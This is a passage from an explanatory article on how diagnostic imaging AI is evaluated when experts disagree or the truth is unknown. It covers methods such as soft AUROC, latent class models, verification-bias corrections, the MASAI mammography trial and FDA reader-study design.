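| | 4–1 | 196 | 79% | 72% | 71% |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 98% | 91% | 90% |
| Lung opacity | 3–2 | 106 | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| | 4–1 | 125 | 83% | 82% | 79% |
| | 5–0 | 269 | 96% | 89% | 89% |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 60% |
| | 4–1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 76% |
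| | 5–0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 72% |

On support devices, the radiologists outscored the models by only 5 to 7 points where the panel had split three to two, but by 26 points where it had been unanimous. The contested images could hardly distinguish good readers from poor ones. They could even reverse a ranking, as the older Gemini 2.5 tended to match or beat Gemini 3 on the three-to-two cases but fell behind it on the unanimous ones. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts score poorly. Unlike the exclusions in the retina and pulmonary embolism studies, this keeps the contested cases in the results. A hospital choosing between two products can compare them on the clear cases and still see how each performs on the contested ones.

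Some of the groups are too small for the conclusions drawn from them. One of the paper's main examples is cardiomegaly, for which it reports F1, a score that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + missed cases)

Over all 500 X-rays, the radiologists' F1 was 0.68 and Gemini 3's was 0.66. In the unanimous group, the radiologists scored 0.70 and Gemini 3 scored 0.35. But only six of the 162 X-rays in that group (3.7%) were positive. The published figures are consistent with Gemini 3 correctly flagging four hearts, missing two and raising about 13 false alarms. If it had found one more of the six, its F1 would have risen to 0.42. The result for support devices is more reliable because about 158 of the 345 unanimous X-rays were positive.

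The model's treatment of the votes is also weak, because five votes give only a rough estimate of what radiologists in general would answer. If 80% of all radiologists would report a finding, a random five will still split three to two in its favour about 20% of the time, and will be unanimous about 33% of the time. Each row of the table therefore mixes images of different difficulty. A further check, on about 200,000 mammograms, cannot test the model. No independent extra reader was available, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by picking at random from the votes that had defined the answer, which guaranteed a match with the prediction.

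A machine can score above the agreement rate, although the paper gives 60% as the expected accuracy of people and machines alike. That figure holds for a reader who answers like an expert picked at random. Suppose 60% of radiologists would call each of a set of images positive, and a system calls all of them positive. The majority of a random panel of five would agree with the system 68% of the time, and the majority of a very large panel would agree nearly always. The system would score higher than individual radiologists by predicting the most popular answer.

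The model takes the popular answer as correct by assumption, so it cannot account for mistakes that a whole panel shares.

### Keeping the split votes

Instead of sorting cases into groups, an evaluator can score the system against the votes directly. Lionetti and colleagues show how to do this for the AUROC, a common measure of how well a system ranks patients. It is the probability that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one. In the "soft" version, an image that three of five experts call positive counts as 0.6 of a positive and 0.4 of a negative. With images sorted from the highest system score to the lowest, and p_i as the share of experts who call image i positive:

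soft AUROC = Σ p_j × (1 − p_i) / (n⁺ × n⁻), summed over all pairs in which image j ranks above image i

Here n⁺ is the sum of all the shares and n⁻ is the number of images minus that sum. Take three images with expert shares of 1.0, 0.6 and 0. A majority vote makes the first two positive, so a system that ranks the second image above the first, and the third last, still has an ordinary AUROC of 1. Its soft AUROC is 0.71, against 0.89 for a system that ranks the images by expert share. The best possible soft score is below 1 because the experts disagree, so readers can't compare it directly with an ordinary AUROC.

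Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on skin photographs and chest X-rays, using both kinds of score. The soft scores were lower and often put a different network first. They also ranked the networks more consistently when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations. The main comparison covered only four networks, and students labelled the skin images, so the study is modest evidence about which products a hospital should choose. But it shows that a routine decision about labels can change which network ranks first. Scoring against vote shares also treats each share as exact, though it may rest on only three or five opinions.

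Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, added that second layer of uncertainty. They used a collection of skin photographs, for each of which a system has to choose among 419 conditions. Several dermatologists had each written a differential diagnosis for every case, which is a list of possible conditions in order of likelihood, with ties allowed. The usual scoring method gives a condition 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third and so on, then divides by the total to get "plausibilities" that add up to 1. The condition with the highest plausibility is treated as the single right answer.

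One of their cases shows what the last step discards. Three of six dermatologists ranked hemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, first, though one of them tied it with melanoma and a skin tag. A fourth listed only melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The other two ranked other conditions first. If tied conditions all receive full points, hemangioma narrowly beats melanoma, 3.5 to 3.33, and becomes the right answer.

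Two systems each produced three possible diagnoses for this case. Model A listed atypical nevus, hemangioma and melanocytic nevus (a nevus is a mole). Model B listed hemangioma, melanocytic nevus and melanoma. Since both lists contain hemangioma, the usual method scores both as correct, although model A left out melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues treat the plausibilities as uncertain. They draw 1,000 alternative sets of plausibilities, each compatible with what the dermatologists wrote. The most plausible condition is hemangioma in some draws and melanoma in others. For each draw, they take the most plausible condition as the right answer and check whether it is on the system's list, then average the results over all draws and cases. On this case, model A's list contained the most plausible condition in 70% of draws and model B's in 100%. With a simpler way of generating the draws, the figures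 were 52% and 99%.

A reliability parameter sets how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, and so how widely the draws vary. Suppose there are only two possible conditions, with plausibilities of 55% and 45%. In the simpler method, the leading condition ranks first in about 63% of draws at a reliability of 10, 84% at 100, and 99.9% at 1,000. With infinite reliability, every draw is identical and the method reduces to ordinary scoring.

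Nobody knows the right value, so Stutz and colleagues ran the evaluation over a range of values. At a medium setting, at least a quarter of the cases had a seriously uncertain top answer, and a system's accuracy across the whole test set could vary by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. Ordinary scoring typically gave higher accuracy than the averaged method. When the researchers required a system's top two or three conditions to match the top two or three in the draw, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the four systems changed. The abstract of their 2025 revision keeps the overall conclusion and reports that performance changes by "multiple percentage points".

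The draws still come from the dermatologists' opinions and a statistical model of how they express them. If all the dermatologists overlook a melanoma, it will almost never be drawn as the right answer. The basic score also ignores severity, so leaving out a melanoma lowers a system's score no more than leaving out an equally likely skin tag. Stutz and colleagues partly addressed this by grouping the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. The experts agreed more about the risk group than about the condition, but the risk group was still uncertain in many cases.

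Disagreement causes similar trouble for systems that return a set of diagnoses. Conformal prediction sizes these sets so that they contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. Researchers usually tune it on cases that each have a single label. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports the results of doing this with the same skin photographs. On average, the sets covered only 62% of the probability that the experts' lists had spread over the possible conditions.

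### Estimating the error rates of the experts

A majority vote gives a careless reader the same weight as a careful one. Instead of weighting readers equally, latent class models estimate each reader's error rates from the pattern of agreement, treating the patient's true condition as a hidden ("latent") variable. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979, using five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

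Readers' error rates can be measured without knowing any right answers if the data contain enough information, and counting the unknowns shows when they do. Each reader has two unknown error rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms. The prevalence is also unknown, so a study with R readers has 2R + 1 unknowns. The data are the number of patients with each pattern of answers, such as yes-yes-no. There are 2^R patterns, but the counts must add up to the number of patients, so only 2^R − 1 of them can vary freely.

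| Readers | Unknowns | Independent counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

Three readers are therefore the minimum for one group of patients. Hui and Walter needed only two because they tested two populations with different prevalences. If each reader's error rates are the same in both populations, there are six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences) and six independent counts, three from each population. *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* gives the general condition that R readers require at least R / (2^(R−1) − 1) populations. Constant error rates are a strong assumption in imaging. Patients at a screening clinic tend to have earlier, fainter disease than patients with symptoms, so the same radiologist may miss more of it.

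Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of test error rates, disease prevalence and relative risk*, applied the three-reader model to chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. Three experienced readers had checked the X-rays for pleural thickening, a scarring of the lung's lining. The calculation first estimates each reader's error rates by comparing their readings with the majority vote. It uses those rates to calculate each worker's probability of having the condition, then uses the probabilities to improve the error-rate estimates. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

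| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases, judged by majority vote | 14.5% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| Missed cases, latent class estimate | 23.5% | 35.6% | 25.1% |
| False alarms, latent class estimate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |

By majority vote, 76 workers had thickening. The latent class estimate is about 91, because it allows for cases that only one reader, or none, identified. It also gives the readers different weights. The published error rates imply that a worker flagged by reader 1 alone has a 27% chance of having the condition, compared with 6% for a worker flagged by reader 2 alone, because reader 2 raises more false alarms. The missed-case rates have standard errors of 11 to 17 percentage points, so the gap between the two methods could be partly due to chance.

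The weakness of the method is again that it assumes independence, meaning that among patients with the same true condition, one reader's mistake does not change the chance that another reader will also be wrong. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* points out that this assumption often fails, because tests may measure the same biological signal or may all work better on severe disease. Suppose 100 patients have a disease that is obvious on the X-ray in 50 of them and invisible in the other 50. Every reader finds the same 50. The model then estimates each reader's sensitivity at 100%, when it is really 50%, and the prevalence at half its true value.

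With three readers, seven unknowns can usually fit seven counts exactly, so no spare count remains to reveal the problem. Walter and Irwig acknowledge that readers 1 and 3 may have shared errors, which would make reader 2 look worse by comparison. A fourth reader leaves six spare counts for checking the fit. Using an AI as that reader helps less than it might seem to, because it uses the same image as the others and may have been trained on similar readers' labels. The Swiss fox study had more varied evidence: necropsy, two ELISA laboratory tests, and a genetic test on the parasite's eggs.

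### Comparing the system with the spread of experts

Another approach is to compare the system with the experts without deciding who is right. The simplest measure is the discrepancy ratio, which is the average disagreement between the system and the experts divided by the average disagreement among the experts. If experts disagree with each other on 20% of cases and the system disagrees with them on 18%, the ratio is 0.9. A value below 1 means the system agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other.

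Kopanichuk, Anokhin and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Medical AI*, proposed two ratios based on agreement, so that higher values are better. They collected 360 conversations between a doctor, or an AI playing one, and someone acting as a patient. Seven physicians and several language models each gave three possible diagnoses for every conversation. For any two participants, "precision" is the share of the nine possible pairs of diagnoses that match, and "recall" is the share of conversations with at least one match. Relative precision (RPAD) compares the system's precision with that of the experts:

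RPAD = [(1 − H) × best P_AE + H × mean P_AE] / [(1 − H) × lowest P_EE + H × mean P_EE]

P_AE is the precision between the system and an expert, and P_EE is the precision between two experts. Relative recall (RRAD) uses the same formula with recall instead of precision. The "hardness" H, between 0 and 1, sets how demanding the comparison is. At H = 1, the formula compares the average P_AE with the average P_EE. At H = 0, it compares the system's agreement with its closest expert to the agreement between the two experts who differ most.

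The choice of H can reverse the verdict. If three experts have pairwise agreement of 70%, 65% and 40%, and a system agrees with them 45%, 30% and 30% of the time, the system's score at H = 0 is 0.45 / 0.40 = 1.13. Kopanichuk and colleagues consider a model worthy of a place among the experts if it scores above 1 at this setting. At H = 1 the score is 0.35 / 0.58 = 0.60, because on average the system agrees with the experts far less than they agree with each other. An acceptance criterion based on this ratio would therefore have to fix H before the test.

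In that study, the language model DeepSeek-V3 scored highest, agreeing with the physicians at least as much as they agreed with one another. But a high ratio can have causes other than skill. A less competent panel disagrees more, which lowers the denominator and raises every system's score. A system can also score above 1 by always giving the most popular answer. If each expert independently chooses diagnosis X with 70% probability and Y with 30%, two experts agree 58% of the time, while a system that always answers X agrees with them 70% of the time. Its score is about 1.2, even on cases where Y is correct. In half of the conversations, two medical experts acted out a set scenario, and the one playing the patient knew the intended disease. The relative scores measure agreement with the seven physicians, not with the intended disease.

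### Measurements with no known true value

Many imaging systems return a number instead of a diagnosis, such as the volume of a tumour or the amount of a radioactive drug in an organ. For these, a group at Washington University developed a relative of the latent class model. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NGSE-Corr*, compare several measuring methods on the same patients without knowing any patient's true value. They assume that each method follows a straight line with added noise:

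measured value = slope × true value + bias + noise

Unlike earlier techniques, this one allows the noise to be correlated between methods, because the methods usually process the same scan. For three methods there are 16 unknowns: three slopes, three biases, six numbers for the size and correlation of the noise, and four for the distribution of true values among patients. A computer searches for the values that make the observed measurements most likely, then ranks the methods by noise divided by slope. A lower ratio means a more precise method.

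Liu and colleagues tested the technique on simulated prostate cancer patients who had received radium-223, a radioactive treatment. Three methods estimated how much of the drug had reached various parts of the body. With 50 patients, the technique identified the most precise method in 95 of 100 trials and ranked all three correctly in 91. With 200 patients, it was right in every trial.

The technique did less well in some simpler simulations, even though every assumption held. It ranked three simulated methods correctly in 77% or 81% of runs when the true values were skewed, depending on the direction of the skew, but in only 53% when their distribution was symmetric. This is probably because shared noise and real differences between patients both make the methods' readings rise and fall together. The shape of the distribution helps to tell them apart, but a symmetric distribution of true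 values looks much like noise.

The ranking also measures only precision. A method that overstates every patient's dose by the same amount could still come first, which would be dangerous if doctors used the figure to keep an organ below a safe limit. The rankings were less accurate when the relationship between measured and true doses was far from a straight line. The technique also assumes that noise is the same at high and low doses, which is often untrue of scanners. Liu and colleagues have not yet validated it on real patients.

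## Testing against biopsy, follow-up and patient outcomes

If every reader of a chest X-ray misses the same tumour, combining their answers will not reveal it. But if the patient starts coughing up blood eight months later, a biopsy will show the tumour. Evidence like this lets researchers compare an AI system's answers with what happened to the patient rather than with expert opinion. It takes longer and costs more to gather than opinions do, and is rarely available for everyone in a study.

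The quickest way to check a diagnostic AI's answer is usually another kind of scan, such as a CT scan to check a chest X-ray or an MRI to check a mammogram. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reports that MRI detects early breast cancer more reliably than mammography and that dense breast tissue does not reduce MRI's sensitivity. But somebody still has to interpret the second scan. A biopsy gives firmer evidence, although the pathologist's reading is also a judgment. Follow-up means waiting to see whether the disease appears. In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients by chance to care with or without the AI and compare the two groups' outcomes. Only a trial can show whether using the AI helps patients, as opposed to whether its answers were right.

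### Verification bias

Doctors mostly biopsy patients who have something suspicious to sample. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans that look for the spread of oesophageal cancer. A doctor can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but a clear scan shows no obvious place to sample. Some other reference tests are too risky for patients who are probably healthy. Angiography, which means threading a tube into the blood vessels and injecting dye, can confirm a clot in the lung, but doctors now consider it unethical for low-risk patients.

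Researchers may therefore know the true condition of nearly every patient an AI system flagged but almost none of those it cleared. If they calculate accuracy from the verified patients alone, verification bias distorts the result. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer. The system flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Doctors biopsy everyone it flagged and a tenth of the rest.

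| | With cancer | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged (all biopsied) | 80 | 90 |
| Cleared | 20 | 810 |
| Cleared but biopsied anyway | 2 | 81 |

Among the biopsied patients, the system appears to have found 80 of 82 cancers, a sensitivity of 98%, and cleared only 81 of 171 healthy patients, a specificity of 47%. These figures leave out 18 of the 20 cancers it missed and 729 of the 810 healthy patients it correctly cleared, because those patients were not biopsied. A hospital that trusted the figures would expect the system to miss one cancer in 41, but it misses one in five. The mistake is common. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites an older review of 112 studies in major medical journals, 54% of which had verification bias.

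The predictive values survive, however. Cancer is present in 47% of the flagged patients. It is also present in 2 of the 83 cleared patients who had a biopsy, or 2.4%, which is the same share as among all 830 cleared patients. Begg and Greenes devised a correction that works backwards from these shares:

corrected sensitivity = (N₊ × d₊) / (N₊ × d₊ + N₋ × d₋)

N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of patients flagged and cleared, and d₊ and d₋ are the shares of biopsied patients in each group who have the disease. In the example, the estimated number of patients with the disease is N₊ × d₊ = 170 × 80/170 = 80 among those flagged and N₋ × d₋ = 830 × 2/83 = 20 among those cleared. The corrected sensitivity is therefore 80 out of 100, or 80%. The same steps for healthy patients give a specificity of 810 out of 900, or 90%.

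The method assumes that, among patients with the same AI result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to be ill than those who did not. Doctors' choices about whom to biopsy often break this assumption. If they chose patients who had a lump despite being cleared by the AI, the 83 biopsies might find 6 cancers instead of 2. The formula would then estimate that the system had missed 60 cancers, and the corrected sensitivity would be 57%. De Groot and colleagues recommend multiple imputation, which fills in each missing biopsy result several times, using everything on record about similar patients. This can account for a lump noted in the file but not for a doctor's unrecorded hunch, and nobody can tell from the data whether such hunches made a difference.

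Even when the assumption holds, the corrected estimate depends on very few patients. The 83 biopsies in the example have about a 12% chance of including none of the 20 missed cancers, which would make the corrected sensitivity 100%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, simulated a screening study of 5,000 people in which 10% had the reference test. The true AUROC was 0.75, but 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.58 and 0.86. A fully verified study of only 100 people would have been about as precise. They also examined a published evaluation of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. It reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, which a single missed case would have reduced to 70%.

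A better remedy is to give the reference test to a random sample of the people who screened negative, as Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022) recommend in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*. But few healthy people want a needle biopsy. In the prostate cancer study that Day and colleagues analysed, 221 men had negative results on all three screening tests, and only one of them had a biopsy. The correction had to rely on his result to estimate how many of the other 220 had cancer. He was also atypical, because he had the biopsy after separate software detected a lesion on his MRI scan.

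### Follow-up in place of biopsy

Many researchers biopsy the flagged patients and follow the others to see who falls ill. Everyone then has a reference result, but the two kinds of result may not mean the same thing. De Groot and colleagues call the resulting error differential verification bias. In one of their examples, doctors checked for a broken elbow by asking the patient to straighten the arm. Patients who could not do it were meant to have an X-ray, and those who could were meant to have a telephone call 7 to 10 days later, but 181 of those who could had an X-ray anyway. When de Groot and colleagues used these patients to recalculate the results against X-rays alone, the negative predictive value fell below the 97% that doctors wanted before relying on the check.

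The more sensitive reference may not be the better one. A pathologist may find a few inflamed cells in an appendix that would have recovered without surgery. Follow-up would class that patient as healthy, and this classification may be more useful to a surgeon deciding whether to operate. De Groot and colleagues advise reporting accuracy separately for each reference.

Longer follow-up can also lower measured sensitivity. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 stored mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, with 39 months of follow-up. The AI's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read each mammogram. Both figures look low, probably in part because more than three years of follow-up includes cancers that were tiny or absent at screening.

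The AI also picked up 25% of the interval cancers, those diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one was due. But it did so on old images, and no woman was called back as a result. A radiologist who saw the AI's warning might have dismissed it. To learn whether AI reduces interval cancers, researchers have to use it during screening and wait to see how many occur.

### The MASAI trial

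Researchers in southern Sweden did this in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), the first randomized trial of AI in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. After each woman's mammogram, a computer randomly assigned her to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read the images, as usual. In the other group, a program called Transpara first gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists could see the scores, and the program also marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. The radiologists made the final decision about every woman, so the trial tested radiologists working with AI, not AI alone.

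The investigators checked for safety once 80,000 women had joined the trial. They could have stopped it if AI-supported screening was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual 5. It found 6.1 per 1,000, against 5.1 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. Detection rates do not include cancers that screening missed, so the trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings and generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening.

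Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) reported the final results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They excluded 19 of these women from the analysis. The interval cancer counts include cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screen.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
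| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers other than luminal A, a less aggressive type | 43 | 59 |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031). The last three rows are simple counts, which Gommers and colleagues present as descriptive.

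### What the non-inferiority margin allows

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. Its investigators set out to show that AI-supported reading was not worse than double reading by more than a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. Because the new procedure saves radiologists so much work, it could be worth adopting even if it found no more cancers. They set the margin at 20%, so the procedure would pass if

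upper end of the confidence interval for the ratio < 1.20

The upper end was 1.18, within the 20% margin, so the procedure passed. It would have failed with a margin of 15%. Lång and colleagues say they chose 20% by weighing the reading workload against the number of interval cancers. At the control group's rate, a 20% increase would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women screened. Statistics cannot determine whether halving the radiologists' work justifies that increase. A country with plenty of radiologists might reasonably insist on a smaller margin than one struggling to keep its screening programme open.

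A procedure can also pass a non-inferiority test while being worse. In the NHS study, the AI's specificity was 94.3% and the first radiologist's was 95.2%. That is about nine more false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, and in a sample of that size the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The AI passed because the gap was within the 5% margin the researchers had set.

MASAI's best single estimate is that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but the trial did not show that the reduction was real. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, and a gap of 11 could easily arise by chance (p = 0.41). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. Many accounts of the trial report the 12% reduction,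 and in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls it a clinically relevant improvement.

Superiority was only a secondary hypothesis, and the trial was far too small to test it reliably. If AI prevents 12% of interval cancers, a trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction.

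### Overdiagnosis

The rise in sensitivity was significant even though the fall in interval cancers was not, because sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found. It goes up when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, instead of 82, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

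AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but interval cancers fell by only 11. Random assignment should have given the two groups roughly the same number of women with cancer, so the other 65 need explaining. Chance may account for some of them. Others may be slow-growing tumours that AI-supported screening found early, with similar tumours in the control group due to be found at a later screen. The rest would be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused symptoms in the patient's lifetime. A woman with an overdiagnosed cancer may have surgery and radiotherapy that cannot benefit her, yet her case raises the measured sensitivity. A biopsy cannot identify overdiagnosis, because the cells are cancerous.

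Overdiagnosis is the greatest concern with low-grade DCIS, which may never become invasive. At the safety check, AI-supported screening had found 60 in situ cancers such as DCIS, compared with 38 in the control group. One expert told the Science Media Centre in 2023 that overdiagnosis would be less of a worry if the cancers in both groups had similar grades and biological types. In later results, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. The panel takes this as a sign of real benefit, though it is not proof, because some small invasive cancers also grow too slowly to do harm.

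If both groups go on to have the same kind of screening and longer follow-up shows the control group's total catching up, AI was finding cancers earlier. A gap that never closes would point to overdiagnosis. Lång and colleagues also plan to look at later screening rounds, because a more sensitive method tends to find unusually many cancers the first time it is used. Earlier detection would still not prove that fewer women die of breast cancer, which MASAI did not measure.

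### Results that arrive after the software has changed

The first woman joined MASAI in April 2021, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. By then the manufacturer had replaced version 1.7 of Transpara, which the trial had used. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares versions 1.7 and 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening detected, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was practically unchanged, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%.

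Nobody has shown that version 2.1 would do at least as well in a trial, though it would be reasonable to expect that. The MASAI team is storing its mammograms so that researchers can run updated software on them. This will show which images a new version flags, though not how radiologists would respond to the flags.

A hospital considering the procedure also has to consider how similar it is to the trial site. All the readings took place at one Swedish centre, on images from one model of mammography machine, and 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Lång and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to places with less experienced readers. The risk is greatest when only one radiologist reads the images, as was the case for more than nine in ten women in the AI group.

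### Patients' own reports as the reference

Many conditions have no equivalent of an interval cancer to count. Osteoarthritis of the knee, for example, may progress for decades without a clear event, and doctors do not biopsy the joint. They usually judge the disease from an X-ray using the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a 0-to-4 scale that dates from the 1950s and was developed in white British populations. The grade matches patients' pain poorly. Some people with badly damaged joints feel little pain, while others with nearly normal X-rays are in severe pain. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients with the same grade, and some researchers have attributed the difference to causes outside the knee, such as stress.

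Jure Leskovec of Stanford and colleagues at Harvard, Chicago and Berkeley tested that explanation in work described by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. They trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays to predict the pain score each patient had reported, then tested it on 1,295 other patients. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Among patients with the same Kellgren–Lawrence grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9% of it. Among patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network's score accounted for 43%.

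The X-rays therefore seem to contain signs of painful damage that the standard grade leaves out. An evaluation with the radiologists' grade as its reference standard would have counted many of the network's most useful answers as errors. When the researchers removed all Black patients from the training set, the network accounted for about half as much of the racial gap as when it was trained on diverse sets of the same size.

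Stanford HAI overstates the study by presenting it as a definitive answer to whether the pain comes from the knee. More than half of the gap remained unexplained. The network's score accounted for only 16% of the variation in pain among patients, compared with 10% for the grade, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using. Pain also differs from joint damage, so it is the right reference for a system meant to identify who is suffering, but not for one meant to measure cartilage loss.

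Later work supports the result but also gives reason for caution. *Identifying significant structural factors associated with knee pain severity* reports that models assessed pain slightly better from features scored on X-rays than from features scored on MRI, even though MRI shows the joint in more detail. In *Standard knee radiographs enable deep learning inference of MRI-defined cartilage*, Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026) inferred cartilage and meniscus damage from ordinary X-rays, using another scan as the reference. This somewhat supports the idea that X-rays hold more information about the joint than the standard grade records.

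Researchers at Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, found a reason for caution using X-rays from the same collection as Leskovec's team. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* explains that they trained models to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the models were surprisingly accurate. The models relied on incidental differences between images, such as the X-ray equipment or the clinic, that correlated with patients' habits, rather than on anything in the knees themselves. When the researchers tried to remove one of these shortcuts, the models mostly relied on another.

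The pain study checked for this problem. Its network still predicted pain better than the grade did within racial and income groups, and the study found no sign that the network depended on the features of a single clinic. These checks make a shortcut less likely, but the Dartmouth results show how hard it is to rule one out within a single collection of images. A test on patients from other hospitals would be more convincing.

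Doctors use the X-ray grade when deciding whom to offer a knee replacement. Leskovec and colleagues estimated that using the network's score instead would raise the share of Black patients' knees potentially eligible for surgery from 11% to 22%. They could not tell from their data whether the operation would relieve these patients' pain. To find out, researchers would have to run a trial in patients with high network scores and low X-ray grades, comparing those offered surgery with those not offered it.

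## How regulators set a pass mark: reader studies and performance goals

Few diagnostic products go through a trial like MASAI before they go on sale. A regulator usually has to decide from a study of several hundred patients or stored images, scored against a reference standard that other experts might dispute. For such a study to give a clear pass or fail, the company has to fix in advance, often after discussion with the regulator, how to establish the right answers, what to measure, and what result is good enough. The last of these is the acceptance criterion, and for an AI system it is often a performance goal, such as a sensitivity above 80%.

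The system has to beat the goal by enough to rule out luck. If it finds 18 of 20 cancers, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval starts at about 70%, so it has not shown that it meets a goal of 80%. If it finds 180 of 200, its measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval starts at about 85%, so it passes. FDA's draft guidance for companies, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), describes this kind of comparison and says that a conclusion based on the measured value alone is not generally acceptable.

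### Testing the software or testing its users

In a standalone test, researchers run the software on a set of cases and compare its answers with the reference standard. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook for regulatory specialists, reports such a test of BriefCase, a triage tool that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung. On 619 X-rays, 139 of them positive, the tool had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8%, and it sent alerts in about 13 seconds.

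A standalone score can be misleading for a product that helps clinicians interpret images. A detection aid that finds 95% of tumours adds nothing if radiologists also miss the other 5%, but one that finds 70% could be more useful if it picks up tumours they tend to overlook. FDA therefore usually wants a reader study as the main evidence for such products. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes these studies as comparisons between a new way of viewing images and an existing one. The design can compare reading X-rays with and without computer aid, or reading slides on a screen and under a microscope.

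### How a reader study works

The usual design is a multi-reader, multi-case study, in which several readers interpret the same cases with and without the AI. The readers should resemble the people who will use the product. A study that recruits only professors of breast imaging reveals little about how a general radiologist would do.

Researchers then choose the cases, nearly always with a higher proportion of disease than a clinic would see. If 1% of patients had cancer, each reader would have to look at 10,000 images to see 100 cancers. DiMe, a digital medicine society, notes in its summary of FDA's advice that such enriched sets need careful design to avoid bias. Readers who know that half the cases are abnormal may become more suspicious than they would be at work. This affects them both with and without the AI, so it distorts the comparison between the two scores less than it distorts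 either score.

In a crossover design, each reader reads every case twice, once with the AI and once without. Half the readers start with the AI and half without, because if everyone read without it first, they might do better the second time simply from having seen the images before. They swap after a washout period, commonly four weeks or more, which gives them time to forget the images. In a simpler design, each reader records an opinion, looks at the AI's output and then immediately revises the opinion if needed. This needs no washout, but some of the improvement may come from looking at the case a second time, and readers may take less care the first time if they know that help is coming.

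Readers usually rate their suspicion on a scale, say from 0 to 100, instead of answering yes or no. Researchers use the ratings to calculate each reader's area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), which measures how well the reader ranks patients with the disease above those without it. If a reader becomes more suspicious of every image by the same amount, her sensitivity rises and her specificity falls, but her AUC stays the same. The AUC therefore measures how well she tells patients apart, regardless of the threshold she chooses. However, an AUC can improve because of changes in ratings that would never alter a decision, so a regulator will also want to see sensitivity and specificity.

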